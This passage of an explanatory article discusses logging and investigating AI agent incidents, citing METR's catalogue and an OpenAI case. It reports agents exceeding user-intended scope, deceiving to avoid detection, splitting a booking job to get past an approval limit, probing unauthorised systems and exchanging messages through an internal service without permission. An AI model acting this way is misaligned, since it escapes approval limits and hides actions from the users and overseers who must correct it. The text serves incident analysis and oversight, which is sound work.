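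METR's own catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows what the brief records might look like. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. The catalogue began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

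METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and deceptiveness as the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. The clinic's booking agent, which split a large job to get past an approval limit, might score fairly high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. But the clinic's narrative doesn't show whether the agent knew it was evading the limit. The agent's reasoning might show this, but as Ezell and colleagues note, public data leaves that reasoning out.

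An in-depth investigation would examine which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner after a narrower one. Analysts could use the log to compare many incidents, but they would need the investigations for explanations, which the log's two scores can't provide.

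Six of the Hugging Face investigation's seven questions closely matched ones METR had proposed, but the investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI studied the training and found that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to use during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. METR and Redwood had not agreed to check OpenAI's claims.

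The incident also shows why a company might want a shared log. Different people at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If the earlier observations had been in a log under "agents communicating without permission", those leaders could have found them with one search.

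A log alone wouldn't have been enough, because the staff who responded on 27 June knew about the messages and still let the test continue. OpenAI now plans to set severity levels that automatically require escalation. It also expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Severity scores can also miss the start of a serious problem. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open some files for a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed. The attempt left a file on an internal service. On its own, the event would probably have received a low score and no investigation. Its importance became clear only after agents started using the same service to exchange messages.
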